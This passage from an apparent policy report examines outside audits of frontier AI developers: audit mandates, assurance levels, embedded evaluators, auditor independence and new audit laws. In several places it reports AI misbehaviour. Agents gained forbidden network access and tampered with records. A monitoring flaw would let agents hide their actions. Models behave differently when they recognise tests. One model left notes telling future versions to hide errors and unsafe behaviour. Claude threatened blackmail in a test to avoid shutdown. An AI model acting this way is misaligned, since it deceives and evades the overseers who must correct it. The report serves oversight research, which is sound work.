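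The committee could specify which events must be reported to it, rather than which documents. It could require a short message within a day whenever an agent gains forbidden network access, staff let a run continue after a confirmed security alert, or managers restart work after a serious compromise. In the Hugging Face case, the committee would have received three messages in about six weeks, for the events of late May, 27 June and 5–7 July, which is few enough for any director to read.

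This count benefits from hindsight. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless, and Not For Private Gain quotes one of its employees admitting that "related incidents have been happening for a while". If hundreds of such alerts reached the committee, it would soon stop reading them. A company could find out how many to expect by applying the proposed rule to its last year of alerts and counting those that would have been sent to the committee.

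When there are many incidents, someone has to sort them. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate only the most serious in depth, ideally with independent researchers. The SSC could apply the same idea by having its own staff or the head of internal audit read the full log and choose which incidents directors need to see. They would also misjudge some incidents, but they would not be deciding whether to report their own mistakes.

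## What an external audit examines

A safety committee's own staff can tell its directors what managers left out, but because these staff work for the organisation, outsiders have little reason to take their word for it. An external auditor can give outsiders better grounds for confidence. How much better depends on the mandate, the agreement that sets out what the auditor will examine and how.

### The parts of a mandate

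A mandate has eight parts. Suppose Osprey's developer hires an auditor before releasing the model and makes the narrowest choice each time:

| Part | The narrow choice | What a wider choice could bring to light |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The version customers will use | An internal version that runs without safeguards |
| Criteria | The developer's own safety framework | A danger that the framework leaves out |
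| Period | The week of the final test | A failed test a month earlier |
| Access | Requests sent to the model through an API, the interface customers' software uses | An engineer who thinks the test was too easy |
| Evidence | Managers' written statements | Logs that contradict those statements |
| Form of conclusion | "We found no sign of a problem" | Positive grounds for believing that the safeguards work |
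| Addressee | The managers | Findings that managers would have kept from directors or the public |
| Follow-up | Managers report that they have fixed any faults | A repair that does not work |

Deciding what to audit causes the most trouble. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a finding that is right about one part of a company but misleading about the whole. An auditor may examine the flagship product and never see a riskier research model. The company may change a filter or add a tool after the auditor has left. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous in combination. The public product may also be well defended while the computers that store the model's weights are not, so a thief could run the model without the safeguards the auditor tested.

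A pilot at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 shows how much the other parts matter. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to attack the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers assessed the system as it stood on 21 July, although OpenAI was expanding it while they worked. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers were not free to disclose that it had done so. OpenAI says it has since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not checked. Readers of the summary can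 therefore be fairly sure that the monitoring had serious weaknesses in July, but they have to rely on OpenAI's own statement that it has fixed them.

### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit report seldom see its mandate, so they can't easily tell a thorough audit from a cursory one. Brundage and colleagues proposed their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026 to make the difference visible:

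| Level | Time | Access | Confidence it gives | Feasible when? (January 2026 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks, on one system | Several versions of the model through an API, its written reasoning, some internal documents and key staff | There are no glaring problems in this system, if the company's statements are true | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Also samples of logs, records of computing use, past incidents, decision records and staff from several departments | The company did what it claimed in the areas examined | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
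| AAL-3, high | Continuing, over several years | Also the inner workings of every model, and authority to examine any system or decision | The company as a whole manages its risks as it claims, and still does | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident logs, inspection of chips and visits at short notice, by several independent teams | The company is not hiding anything significant | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

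At AAL-1, auditors accept most of what the company tells them without verifying it. They can catch a dangerous ability that standard tests reveal, or a policy that plainly conflicts with the company's own documents. They would miss an ability that only a skilled attacker could draw out, a written procedure that staff ignore, or a model the company didn't mention. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing through an API produced no evidence that the system could reliably help with novel cyber attacks.

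AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on what they see for themselves. They rerun some of the company's tests, read the release checklists and ask staff how decisions are really made. This can reveal that the company was careless or reported only its best results. They also check that the model they examined is the one customers are using. They could conclude, for example, that they had reproduced the company's capability tests and that staff had followed the release procedure.

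At AAL-3, auditors follow major decisions as the company makes them, including the start of training runs and any exceptions to safety rules. Automated monitoring alerts them when a model's behaviour drifts or an undeclared training run appears, and their certificate weakens automatically after a material change. At AAL-4, auditors assume that the company may be trying to deceive them. Training a large model takes many chips for a long time, so auditors who can account for the chips can limit how much the company could be hiding. The proposal also includes bounties for whistleblowers who reveal undeclared computing power.

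Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, which they define as systems no more than a year behind the best. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the most advanced developers, such as companies that have produced a system within three months of the best at any time in the past year. They consider AAL-3 very difficult at present and AAL-4 infeasible.

An audit lasting several weeks to a few months costs an estimated $300,000–$600,000, an AAL-2 audit about $1 million or more, and audits at the top two levels several million dollars a year. These sums are far more than ARIA paid for its financial audit, but tiny compared with what investors paid for Anthropic's shares. Finding qualified auditors is harder than funding the audits.

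A higher level means more confidence in the audit's conclusion. For example, an AAL-3 audit could establish very firmly that a company's safeguards are poor. The level goes out of date, so Brundage and colleagues recommend much the same mix of periodic and automated checks as Gomez and colleagues do for internal audit, with extra reviews after training runs, releases and incidents.

### The industry's narrower account

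The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, gives outside assessors a more modest role in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). They can confirm the developer's own work, test the model using their own methods, or supply skills and staff the developer lacks.

Confirmation comes closest to an audit. Outsiders may rerun important tests, especially when a model has scored just below a danger threshold. They may review the method, for example by asking whether a hacking exercise measures real attacking skill or only puzzle-solving. Or they may examine the whole argument from the test results to the claim that the model is safe. These approaches catch different faults. For example, rerunning a test might reveal that someone originally ran it with the wrong settings, which a review of the test's design alone would miss.

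The Forum expressly excludes broader auditing and regulatory compliance checks. It describes its members' practices rather than setting standards. Developers decide when to bring in assessors and how deeply the assessors look. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) similarly defines third-party assessments as evaluations of models that confirm or add to the evidence on safety claims.

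This account allows for good technical work, and an outside biologist may well find more flaws in a test for biological weapons risk than an accountant would. But an assessor following it would not ask whether the safety committee saw the result, or what staff were doing with an unreleased model. The developer also chooses when the assessment happens, so the assessor may arrive after the decision that most needed checking.

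### What outsiders have examined so far

Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators had only the same access as ordinary users at the start of 2026. Government institutes and a few specialist groups had more.

The institutes mostly test models and products. In 2025 CAISI, the US government's evaluation body, got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and later attacked the released version. It found two security flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker because of the product's other defences. CAISI then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent and took control in about half of its attempts, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). OpenAI says such work has improved its security. CAISI learned a lot about the product from this exercise, but nothing about how OpenAI decides what to release.

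METR has done more of the work that resembles an audit, by reviewing the reports in which Anthropic argues that its models' risks are acceptable. Brundage and colleagues count the first of these reviews (METR, 2025) among the earliest AAL-1 audits. For the next (METR, 2026), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text of its report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR assessed both the argument and the redactions, and tried to mark where its own conclusions rested on evidence that readers could not see.

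These reviews can go against the company. In May METR (2026) examined the part about AI speeding up AI research in Anthropic's February risk report, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its model. METR thought the survey was of little use as evidence of the overall risk because of its sample size, the wording of its questions and earlier research showing how badly people estimate such effects. An auditor can reach a finding like this without proving that the model is dangerous, and directors would want to know about it before relying on the report.

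METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risk from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use themselves, which a pre-release test would miss. The four companies let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. Each company received a private report. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, each company could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control over the public version.

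The investigation of the Hugging Face attack had a narrower mandate that excluded the earlier warnings. An investigation of one incident also cannot show how common such incidents are. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". To test an allegation like that, an auditor would need the full incident log and the freedom to choose which entries to investigate.

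### Who now works inside the developers

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would take in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with continuing access to its systems and staff. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI, with "employee-like access". By late November the two companies had announced these arrangements:

| Evaluator | Developer | What it examines | Main limits |
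|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture | Anthropic | Details still open when Anthropic named it in September | Not settled at the time |
| METR, six people | Anthropic | Risk levels, incidents and company practices | No customer data, privileged legal messages or, normally, model architecture |
| Apollo Research, six people | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months; approved staff only |
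| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run; a second assessment, of monitoring, not yet agreed |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's team at Anthropic has the widest access. Its members have desks, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff, and the company encourages employees to talk to them as they would to a colleague. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, which reported the arrangement in October, adds that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. The company can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed beforehand, and METR can say publicly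 if it thinks the redactions go too far.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that on 5 October both companies still wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic disputed that this described all its talks, but acknowledged that it reserves the right to approve reports by evaluators it has not worked with before. A new evaluator under such a contract could find something serious and be unable to tell anyone outside the company.

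OpenAI's agreements, signed on 16 November, are narrower. Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developer, that strong tests do not elicit such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. The claims are well chosen, and Apollo will publish two reports on them. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because the information looks bad, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo had not announced a start date.

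Information from employees is harder for Apollo to use. Apollo may talk only to staff OpenAI has approved, and if anyone else approaches its team, it must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. It cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the evaluator Sydney Von Arx complained that nobody has access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to meet other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

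The list of approved staff matters because the most useful witness may be someone managers would not think to include. For example, the OpenAI team that first saw agents using a message board might not have been on an assessor's list. Employees may also hesitate to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three researchers in October for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information, and that two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, the dismissals will make cautious employees more reluctant to volunteer information.

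In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the pilots fall well short of Altman's promise. He also points out that none of the evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That check is central to AAL-2. Apollo's four-month pilot would be long enough for that level, but it covers how models behave, not how the company makes decisions. METR's access at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2, and in some respects goes beyond it. "Embedded" describes where evaluators sit, so how much confidence their findings deserve also depends on their mandate.

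### One claim, examined three ways

Suppose Osprey has reached the Critical level for cyber attack, and its developer claims that the safeguards are sufficient for a public release. This claim involves several smaller ones: that filters block requests for attacks, that monitoring catches what the filters miss, that nobody can steal the weights, and that the right people approved the release on sound evidence.

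The developer first hires a team to test its model, Osprey, for three weeks. The team makes 300 attempts to get a working attack out of Osprey, and all of them fail. If one attempt in 100 succeeded, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be about 5%, so the true success rate is probably below 1%. But it could still be 0.5%, in which case criminals who tried 10,000 times would succeed about 50 times. The estimate also assumes that the team's attempts resemble those of real attackers, who may know a trick the team does not. The team can also switch off the filters to learn how much harm someone who got past them could do with Osprey. The test does not cover the security of the weights or who approved the release.

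Next, auditors spend four months on a process audit. They rerun a sample of the developer's tests, compare the tested version with the one on sale, read the committee's papers and interview staff. They might find that engineers ran the filter test five times and sent the committee only the best result, and that 40 employees use a version of Osprey with no filters. The 300 attempts could not have revealed either fact. The auditors can now say whether the developer followed its own rules for this release, but only up to the day they finished.

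Three weeks later, customers complain that Osprey refuses harmless requests, and a manager loosens the filter. Under a continuous audit, software compares the live settings with those the auditors examined and alerts the auditors to the change. They suspend their conclusion until someone has repeated the test. They would also see a new training run begin and could ask whether the committee had approved it. A continuous audit works only where activity is monitored, and OpenAI lacked monitoring for the evaluations behind the Hugging Face attack.

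Auditors can tell the committee whether the developer's estimate of successful attacks per year is credible, but the committee itself has to decide how many would be acceptable.

### Weak criteria, leaks and models that behave well in tests

An accountant can check a company's accounts against detailed rules built up over decades, but AI evaluators have nothing comparable. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute criticised tests for "scheming", in which researchers look for models that covertly pursue their own goals. It found that many relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions and led to exaggerated interpretations. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* cites an Anthropic test in which Claude threatened to expose a fictional user's affair to avoid being shut down. Most coverage did not stress that the researchers had repeatedly tried to elicit blackmail. The test showed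 that the model could resort to blackmail under pressure, but not how often it would in ordinary use.

Audit criteria also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated a model as a chatbot answering questions. This is a poor way to test an agent that works unattended for hours. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of assessors, has published a first standard, AEF-1. Brundage, who co-founded the nonprofit research institute AVERI, calls it a "bronze standard" in *The Launch of AVERI* and wants a far more detailed one.

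There is good reason to distrust a certificate that declares a model safe, but companies should not put off auditing, because an auditor needs no new science to find out which version the company tested or whether the committee saw every result. The main weakness of such an audit is that a company that promises little will pass easily, so auditors should report what the criteria leave out as well as whether the company met them.

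Developers' fear of leaks is reasonable too. An evaluator who sees how one company trains its models may work for a rival next year, and attackers also target evaluators. METR's *Updates* records that in 2026 attackers stole one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Companies have ways to reduce this risk. In the summer pilot at OpenAI, employees accompanied the two researchers, whose company-issued devices never left the premises. METR separates its team at Anthropic from colleagues who work with the company on other projects. Evaluators can also keep their tests from the developer, which could train its model to pass if it saw the questions in advance. In a pilot between AVERI and Google DeepMind, Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*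 (2026).

Some conflict will remain, because the details a company most wants to protect may be the ones that determine the risk. Anthropic, for example, excludes model architecture, though it says it will generally try to share such information when the stakes justify it. For such cases, Brundage and colleagues borrow a rule from financial auditing. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, to discourage secrecy.

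The hardest objection is that a clean test result may show only that the model recognised the test. Research by Apollo and OpenAI found that models may behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. During training, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also began leaving notes that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

Auditors need evidence of how the model behaves when nothing suggests it is being tested, such as records of its ordinary work inside the company. More hours of the same testing would not help much. Auditors can also study what training rewarded and whether the model's written reasoning matches its actions. Apollo's mandate covers all of these, so it is more valuable than its narrow scope suggests. But agents can tamper with records, as some did in the Hugging Face incident. METR now argues that companies should secure their monitoring tools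 as carefully as any other critical system.

The assurance levels only partly address this problem, because they rise mainly with an auditor's ability to detect mistakes and deception by the company. An honest company could give its auditors access to every record and still be wrong about a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test.

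## Who chooses, pays and checks the auditor

An auditor with full access to a developer's records may still report too favourably if the developer chose the auditor, pays its fee and decides whether to rehire it.

### Leniency without fraud

Suppose Osprey's developer wants an audit of its claim that fewer than 0.3% of attempted attacks get past the model's filters. Five firms could do the work. All would test honestly, but their different methods would give figures of 0.2%, 0.4%, 0.5%, 0.6% and 0.9%. A developer that knows how the firms test hires the first one and passes without asking anyone to lie, and the other four learn that strict methods lose customers.

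Auditors also make many small judgements, such as when to stop testing or whether to call a fault "significant". An auditor who hopes to keep a client will tend to settle these in the client's favour, often without noticing. Auditors who test thoroughly also get undercut, because a company that only wants a certificate will pick the cheapest auditor.

### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a remedy with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, a state in India. Since 1996 Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire auditors to measure their pollution three times a year and report it to the regulator. On paper, the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But regulators, auditors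 and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

The study covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that needed an audit by a private firm. The researchers chose 233 at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

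- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the rest 40,000 or 35,000.

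Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some plants under the old system. Auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit for particulates, a type of air pollution, but the colleges found that 59% were. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to do this. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

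About six months after the last audit visits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The reduction was mainly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, so the share of readings within the limit barely rose. A few extreme readings also inflated the estimated effect, which roughly halved when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings.

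The researchers tested the four parts as one package, so nobody knows how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay helped. But the change applied to every plant in the new system at the same time, so there was no randomised comparison. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor on a fixed fee can still take a bribe if nobody re-checks the readings. Even with re-checks, an auditor can still profit from a reputation for leniency if plants choose their auditors.

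Honest reports also had consequences in Gujarat, where the regulator had cut off water or electricity at about a tenth of these plants in the year before the study. An AI developer has less reason to improve if it can ignore a bad audit.

### Financial audit after Enron

American financial auditing took a different route, keeping the client's choice of auditor and adding supervision. The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding its debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and another $27 million from consulting and other work. The total was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but Enron mattered far more to the partners who handled its account. In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which made four main changes for listed companies:

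- Auditors may not sell their audit clients certain other services, such as bookkeeping or the design of financial systems.
- An audit committee of independent directors hires, pays and oversees the auditor.
- The partner who leads an audit must hand over to someone else after five years.
- A nonprofit, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), registers and inspects audit firms and can fine or bar them.

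Congress did not require companies to change audit firms, though three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, had argued for such a rule. Auditors in Gujarat filed false reports despite the three-year limit there, which suggests that the rule would not have been enough.

Inspection seems to have helped. Some foreign governments barred the PCAOB from inspecting their auditors. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* compared foreign companies listed in the United States and found higher-quality audits where the PCAOB could inspect the auditor, although countries that refused access may differ in other ways. *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015) found that investors responded more strongly to companies' earnings news once the inspection regime had begun, presumably because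 they trusted the figures more, though this does not show that the figures were more accurate. In a summary of the work, Leuz (2015) disclosed that he was an economic adviser to the PCAOB and that Gipper was a research fellow there.

The PCAOB's own inspection results are harder to interpret. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) tracks how often inspectors found that one of the four largest firms had issued an opinion without enough evidence. The rate was 26% of inspected audits in the 2022 and 2023 inspections, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 28% to 5% in a single year. If the earlier trend had continued, the 2025 rate for the four firms would have been 14–17%.

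The low rate of faults may mean that audit firms have improved or that inspectors have become more lenient. Before the latest results, the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Audit firms see a draft of each report and have 30 days to object to its findings. A post on CLS Blue Sky Blog suggests that the new board removed some findings at the firms' request, but acknowledges that this is speculation because the process is confidential. A low rate of faults is therefore reassuring only if the inspector is also independent, and the PCAOB's independence depends on the SEC, which appoints its board.

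### Ties between AI assessors and developers

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full time on outside safety assessment of frontier AI. METR had 21–50 staff and Apollo Research had 15–20. With so few assessors, developers have less room to shop around, but assessors also have few possible clients and can't easily afford to lose one. In other fields, auditors commonly treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of their annual fees as a threat to their independence. An assessor whose fees came equally from five frontier developers would get 20% from each.

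METR avoids this problem by taking no money from AI companies and refusing donations from employees of frontier developers. It does accept "significant free tokens", meaning credit for running the companies' models. It also needs the companies' permission for access to unreleased models, internal records and staff, and they can stop granting it. Brundage and colleagues warn that assessors may feel pressure to soften findings to keep their access. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between assessors and developers.

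Donors may also have an interest in the results. METR has received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main funder, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. An investment like that could give a donor a reason to prefer reassuring findings, while donors who fear that developers will lose control of AI might prefer alarming ones. None of this shows that METR has changed a conclusion to suit anyone, but readers of its reports should know who its donors are, and METR publishes a list.

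Accenture's position is closer to Andersen's. Anthropic pays it directly for its work as an embedded evaluator, and the two were already partners, having announced a deal in December 2025 that includes a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this with an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture's revenue is about $70 billion a year, so a limit on revenue from one client would not rule out this conflict. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the company's requirements, including that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. The equity requirement is easier for Accenture to meet. The joint business is the larger worry, and Anthropic should explain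 how it keeps the evaluation separate.

Personal ties are harder to regulate. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally count as conflicted, and concludes that METR cannot be a meaningful check. That conclusion goes too far, since METR has publicly rejected the reasoning in part of an Anthropic risk report. Friendship could still affect decisions that readers never see, such as which question to drop when time runs short.

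Assessors and developers also recruit from the same small group of people. METR's founder wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that METR needs staff who might otherwise work at frontier developers and has to compete with those developers on pay. An evaluator who hopes to join a developer later has a reason not to offend it. Financial auditing deals with this through cooling-off periods. American law bars a firm from auditing a company for a year if a member of its audit team leaves to become that company's chief executive or chief financial officer. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for moves in both directions, but accept that AI may have too few experts for long ones. They suggest that someone who has recently left a developer could do a narrow technical task on an audit but not lead it. They also say that lead auditors should own no shares in the company and that everyone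 else involved should disclose theirs.

Secrecy makes all these conflicts harder to judge. Developers and assessors usually negotiate each contract separately and publish little of it, so readers can't tell whether cautious wording in a report reflects the evidence or the contract. Confidentiality can also prevent re-checks like Gujarat's, because a second assessor can't repeat the work without seeing the same evidence. Developers could solve this by agreeing in the first contract that an inspector may read the auditor's working papers.

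### Four ways to appoint an auditor

Some of these conflicts would weaken if the developer's managers did not choose the auditor. There are at least three alternatives:

| Who appoints | Who would probably pay | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's managers | The developer | They can start quickly and know which skills they need | They can pick a lenient auditor and drop a strict one |
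| The board's audit committee | The developer | Managers can't dismiss the auditor over bad news | Directors may share the managers' interests or rely on their advice |
| A regulator, from a register of approved firms | All developers, through a levy | Developers can't shop around | It needs a law, several qualified firms and a regulator that can resist pressure |
| A public auditor | Taxpayers, or developers through fees set by law | It doesn't need the developer to hire it again | It may lack technical staff, and the government may want the developer to succeed |

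Developers could adopt the audit committee method without waiting for a law. A safety committee could do the same job if its members know more about AI than the directors who oversee the accounts. The committee should hire the assessor for several years at a fixed fee, so that a harsh report does not cost the assessor next year's income. This arrangement would work less well where directors depend on the chief executive for their seats.

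A register comes closest to the Gujarat system, especially if the regulator assigns firms at random and sets a fee that covers the work. But random assignment needs a reasonable number of firms. If only four teams can assess a model's cyber capabilities and two of them have conflicts of interest, the developer can easily guess which team will be assigned. A regulator might have to start by rotating assignments among the available firms and training more assessors.

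Public auditors are well protected from the people they audit. Britain's, for example, serves a single ten-year term. But most staff at public audit offices are trained to examine accounts and public spending, and the offices would struggle to match developers' pay. A government may also have a conflict of interest if it is a developer's customer or wants the developer to beat foreign rivals. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict when it both promoted reactors and licensed them.

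Who pays the auditor is a separate choice. Brundage and colleagues consider payment by insurers, business customers, a regulator's fund or an industry levy. They think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention but recommend no single model, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. An insurer that pays for a developer's accidents wants to know how likely they are. But policies cap payouts, so the insurer has less reason to fund research into disasters that would cost far more than the cap.

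### A board to set standards for audits

In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) propose a permanent body to write and revise the rules for AI audits. They distinguish standards for AI systems, which cover what a system must do, from audit standards, which cover how someone should examine it. They object to fixed standards mainly because such standards go out of date. A standard written for ChatGPT in 2022 would have been inadequate by the end of 2023, because OpenAI had changed the underlying models and added images. In early 2023, programmers also built AutoGPT, software that made text-only models carry out multi-step plans. No internal audit of those models had tested for this.

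The board would keep revising its methods, with continuing involvement from the public, developers and governments. Audits would cover the training data, the development process and the company's safety culture, as well as the finished model. Manheim and colleagues take aviation, nuclear power, accounting and medicines as precedents, because each has an independent body that maintains standards. They think standards written by the AI industry lack credibility.

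Better standards would not stop a developer from choosing the most lenient firm that meets them. Brundage and colleagues go further and propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that would also accredit firms, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation. One way to inspect an audit is to have a second auditor repeat it with the same access. To protect the new body from capture, they want many of its board members to come from outside both AI and auditing, its funding to come from varied sources, and several governments to share the power to appoint and remove members. Sharing that power would make it harder for one agency to replace nearly the whole board, as the SEC did at the PCAOB.

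Re-checks will be harder to interpret than they were in Gujarat. The colleges there measured the same pollutants at the same outlets by the same methods, so a large and consistent gap pointed to a dishonest or careless auditor. Two careful teams could disagree about whether Osprey is hiding its abilities, even if neither is lenient. A standards board could begin with questions on which competent auditors should agree, such as which version the developer tested, whether the safety committee saw every result, and how many attacks from a secret shared set got past the filters. Accuracy pay should be limited to questions like these, because if it also covered open scientific judgements, auditors would earn most by guessing what the inspector thinks.

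## Laws and agreements that require outside audit

Developers have mostly admitted outside assessors voluntarily, and can stop when an agreement expires. In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require annual outside audits of the largest developers. California passed two laws in September about who may do such work. New York dropped compulsory audits from its law. The European Union's AI Act relies more on a regulator that can inspect models itself, though a Code of Practice under the Act calls for companies to use outside evaluators. Six companies also signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026.

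| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with over 10²⁶ operations | Auditors and verification bodies | Same thresholds as Illinois | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Six signatories |
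| What do outsiders check? | Compliance with the developer's own framework and with publication rules | AI risks, by standards still to be written | Nothing compulsory | Systemic risks of the model | Whether controls work as intended |
| Who picks them? | The developer | The state designates or registers candidates | The developer, if it uses any | The developer, but the Commission can appoint its own experts | The developer |
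| Who sees the result? | The public and the state, with redactions | The state gets yearly reports from verification bodies | The public gets a summary of outsiders' involvement | The Commission, and sometimes the public in summary | A board committee |
| What follows a bad finding? | Possible fine of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Depends on the law or contract behind the audit | Same fines, for breaking the framework | Orders to fix, restrict or withdraw the model; fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The committee should see that the company fixes the fault |
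| When does it start? | Audits from 1 January 2028 | State agency must act by 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | On signature |

### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also called SB 315, passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Each large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how the company sets danger thresholds, applies safeguards, protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of internal use. Every year, the developer must hire a third party to audit its compliance with these requirements.

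Some parts of this mandate are good. Auditors get all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company can make them read the materials on its premises and forbid them to take notes, but it can't refuse them access. The auditors must describe any material departure from the rules and assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real power. The lead auditor must sign the report.

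However, the Act grants access to "materials" and doesn't mention interviews or tests of the model. An auditor who wants to question an engineer in private should have that right written into the contract. The audit also covers only the section of the Act on frameworks and publication. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours under another section, so the auditor has to check the company's procedure for handling incidents but doesn't have to check whether the company reported them.

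The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, so the auditor can't own shares in the developer. The fee can't depend on the result. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a joint business like the one between Accenture and Anthropic would count. The Act also has no rules on rotation, cooling-off periods or random assignment. A developer can therefore look for a lenient auditor, as the plants in Gujarat could.

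Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which hardly exist yet for frontier AI. They must also have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Few firms have this experience, and those that do the first audits will probably set the practices that others follow.

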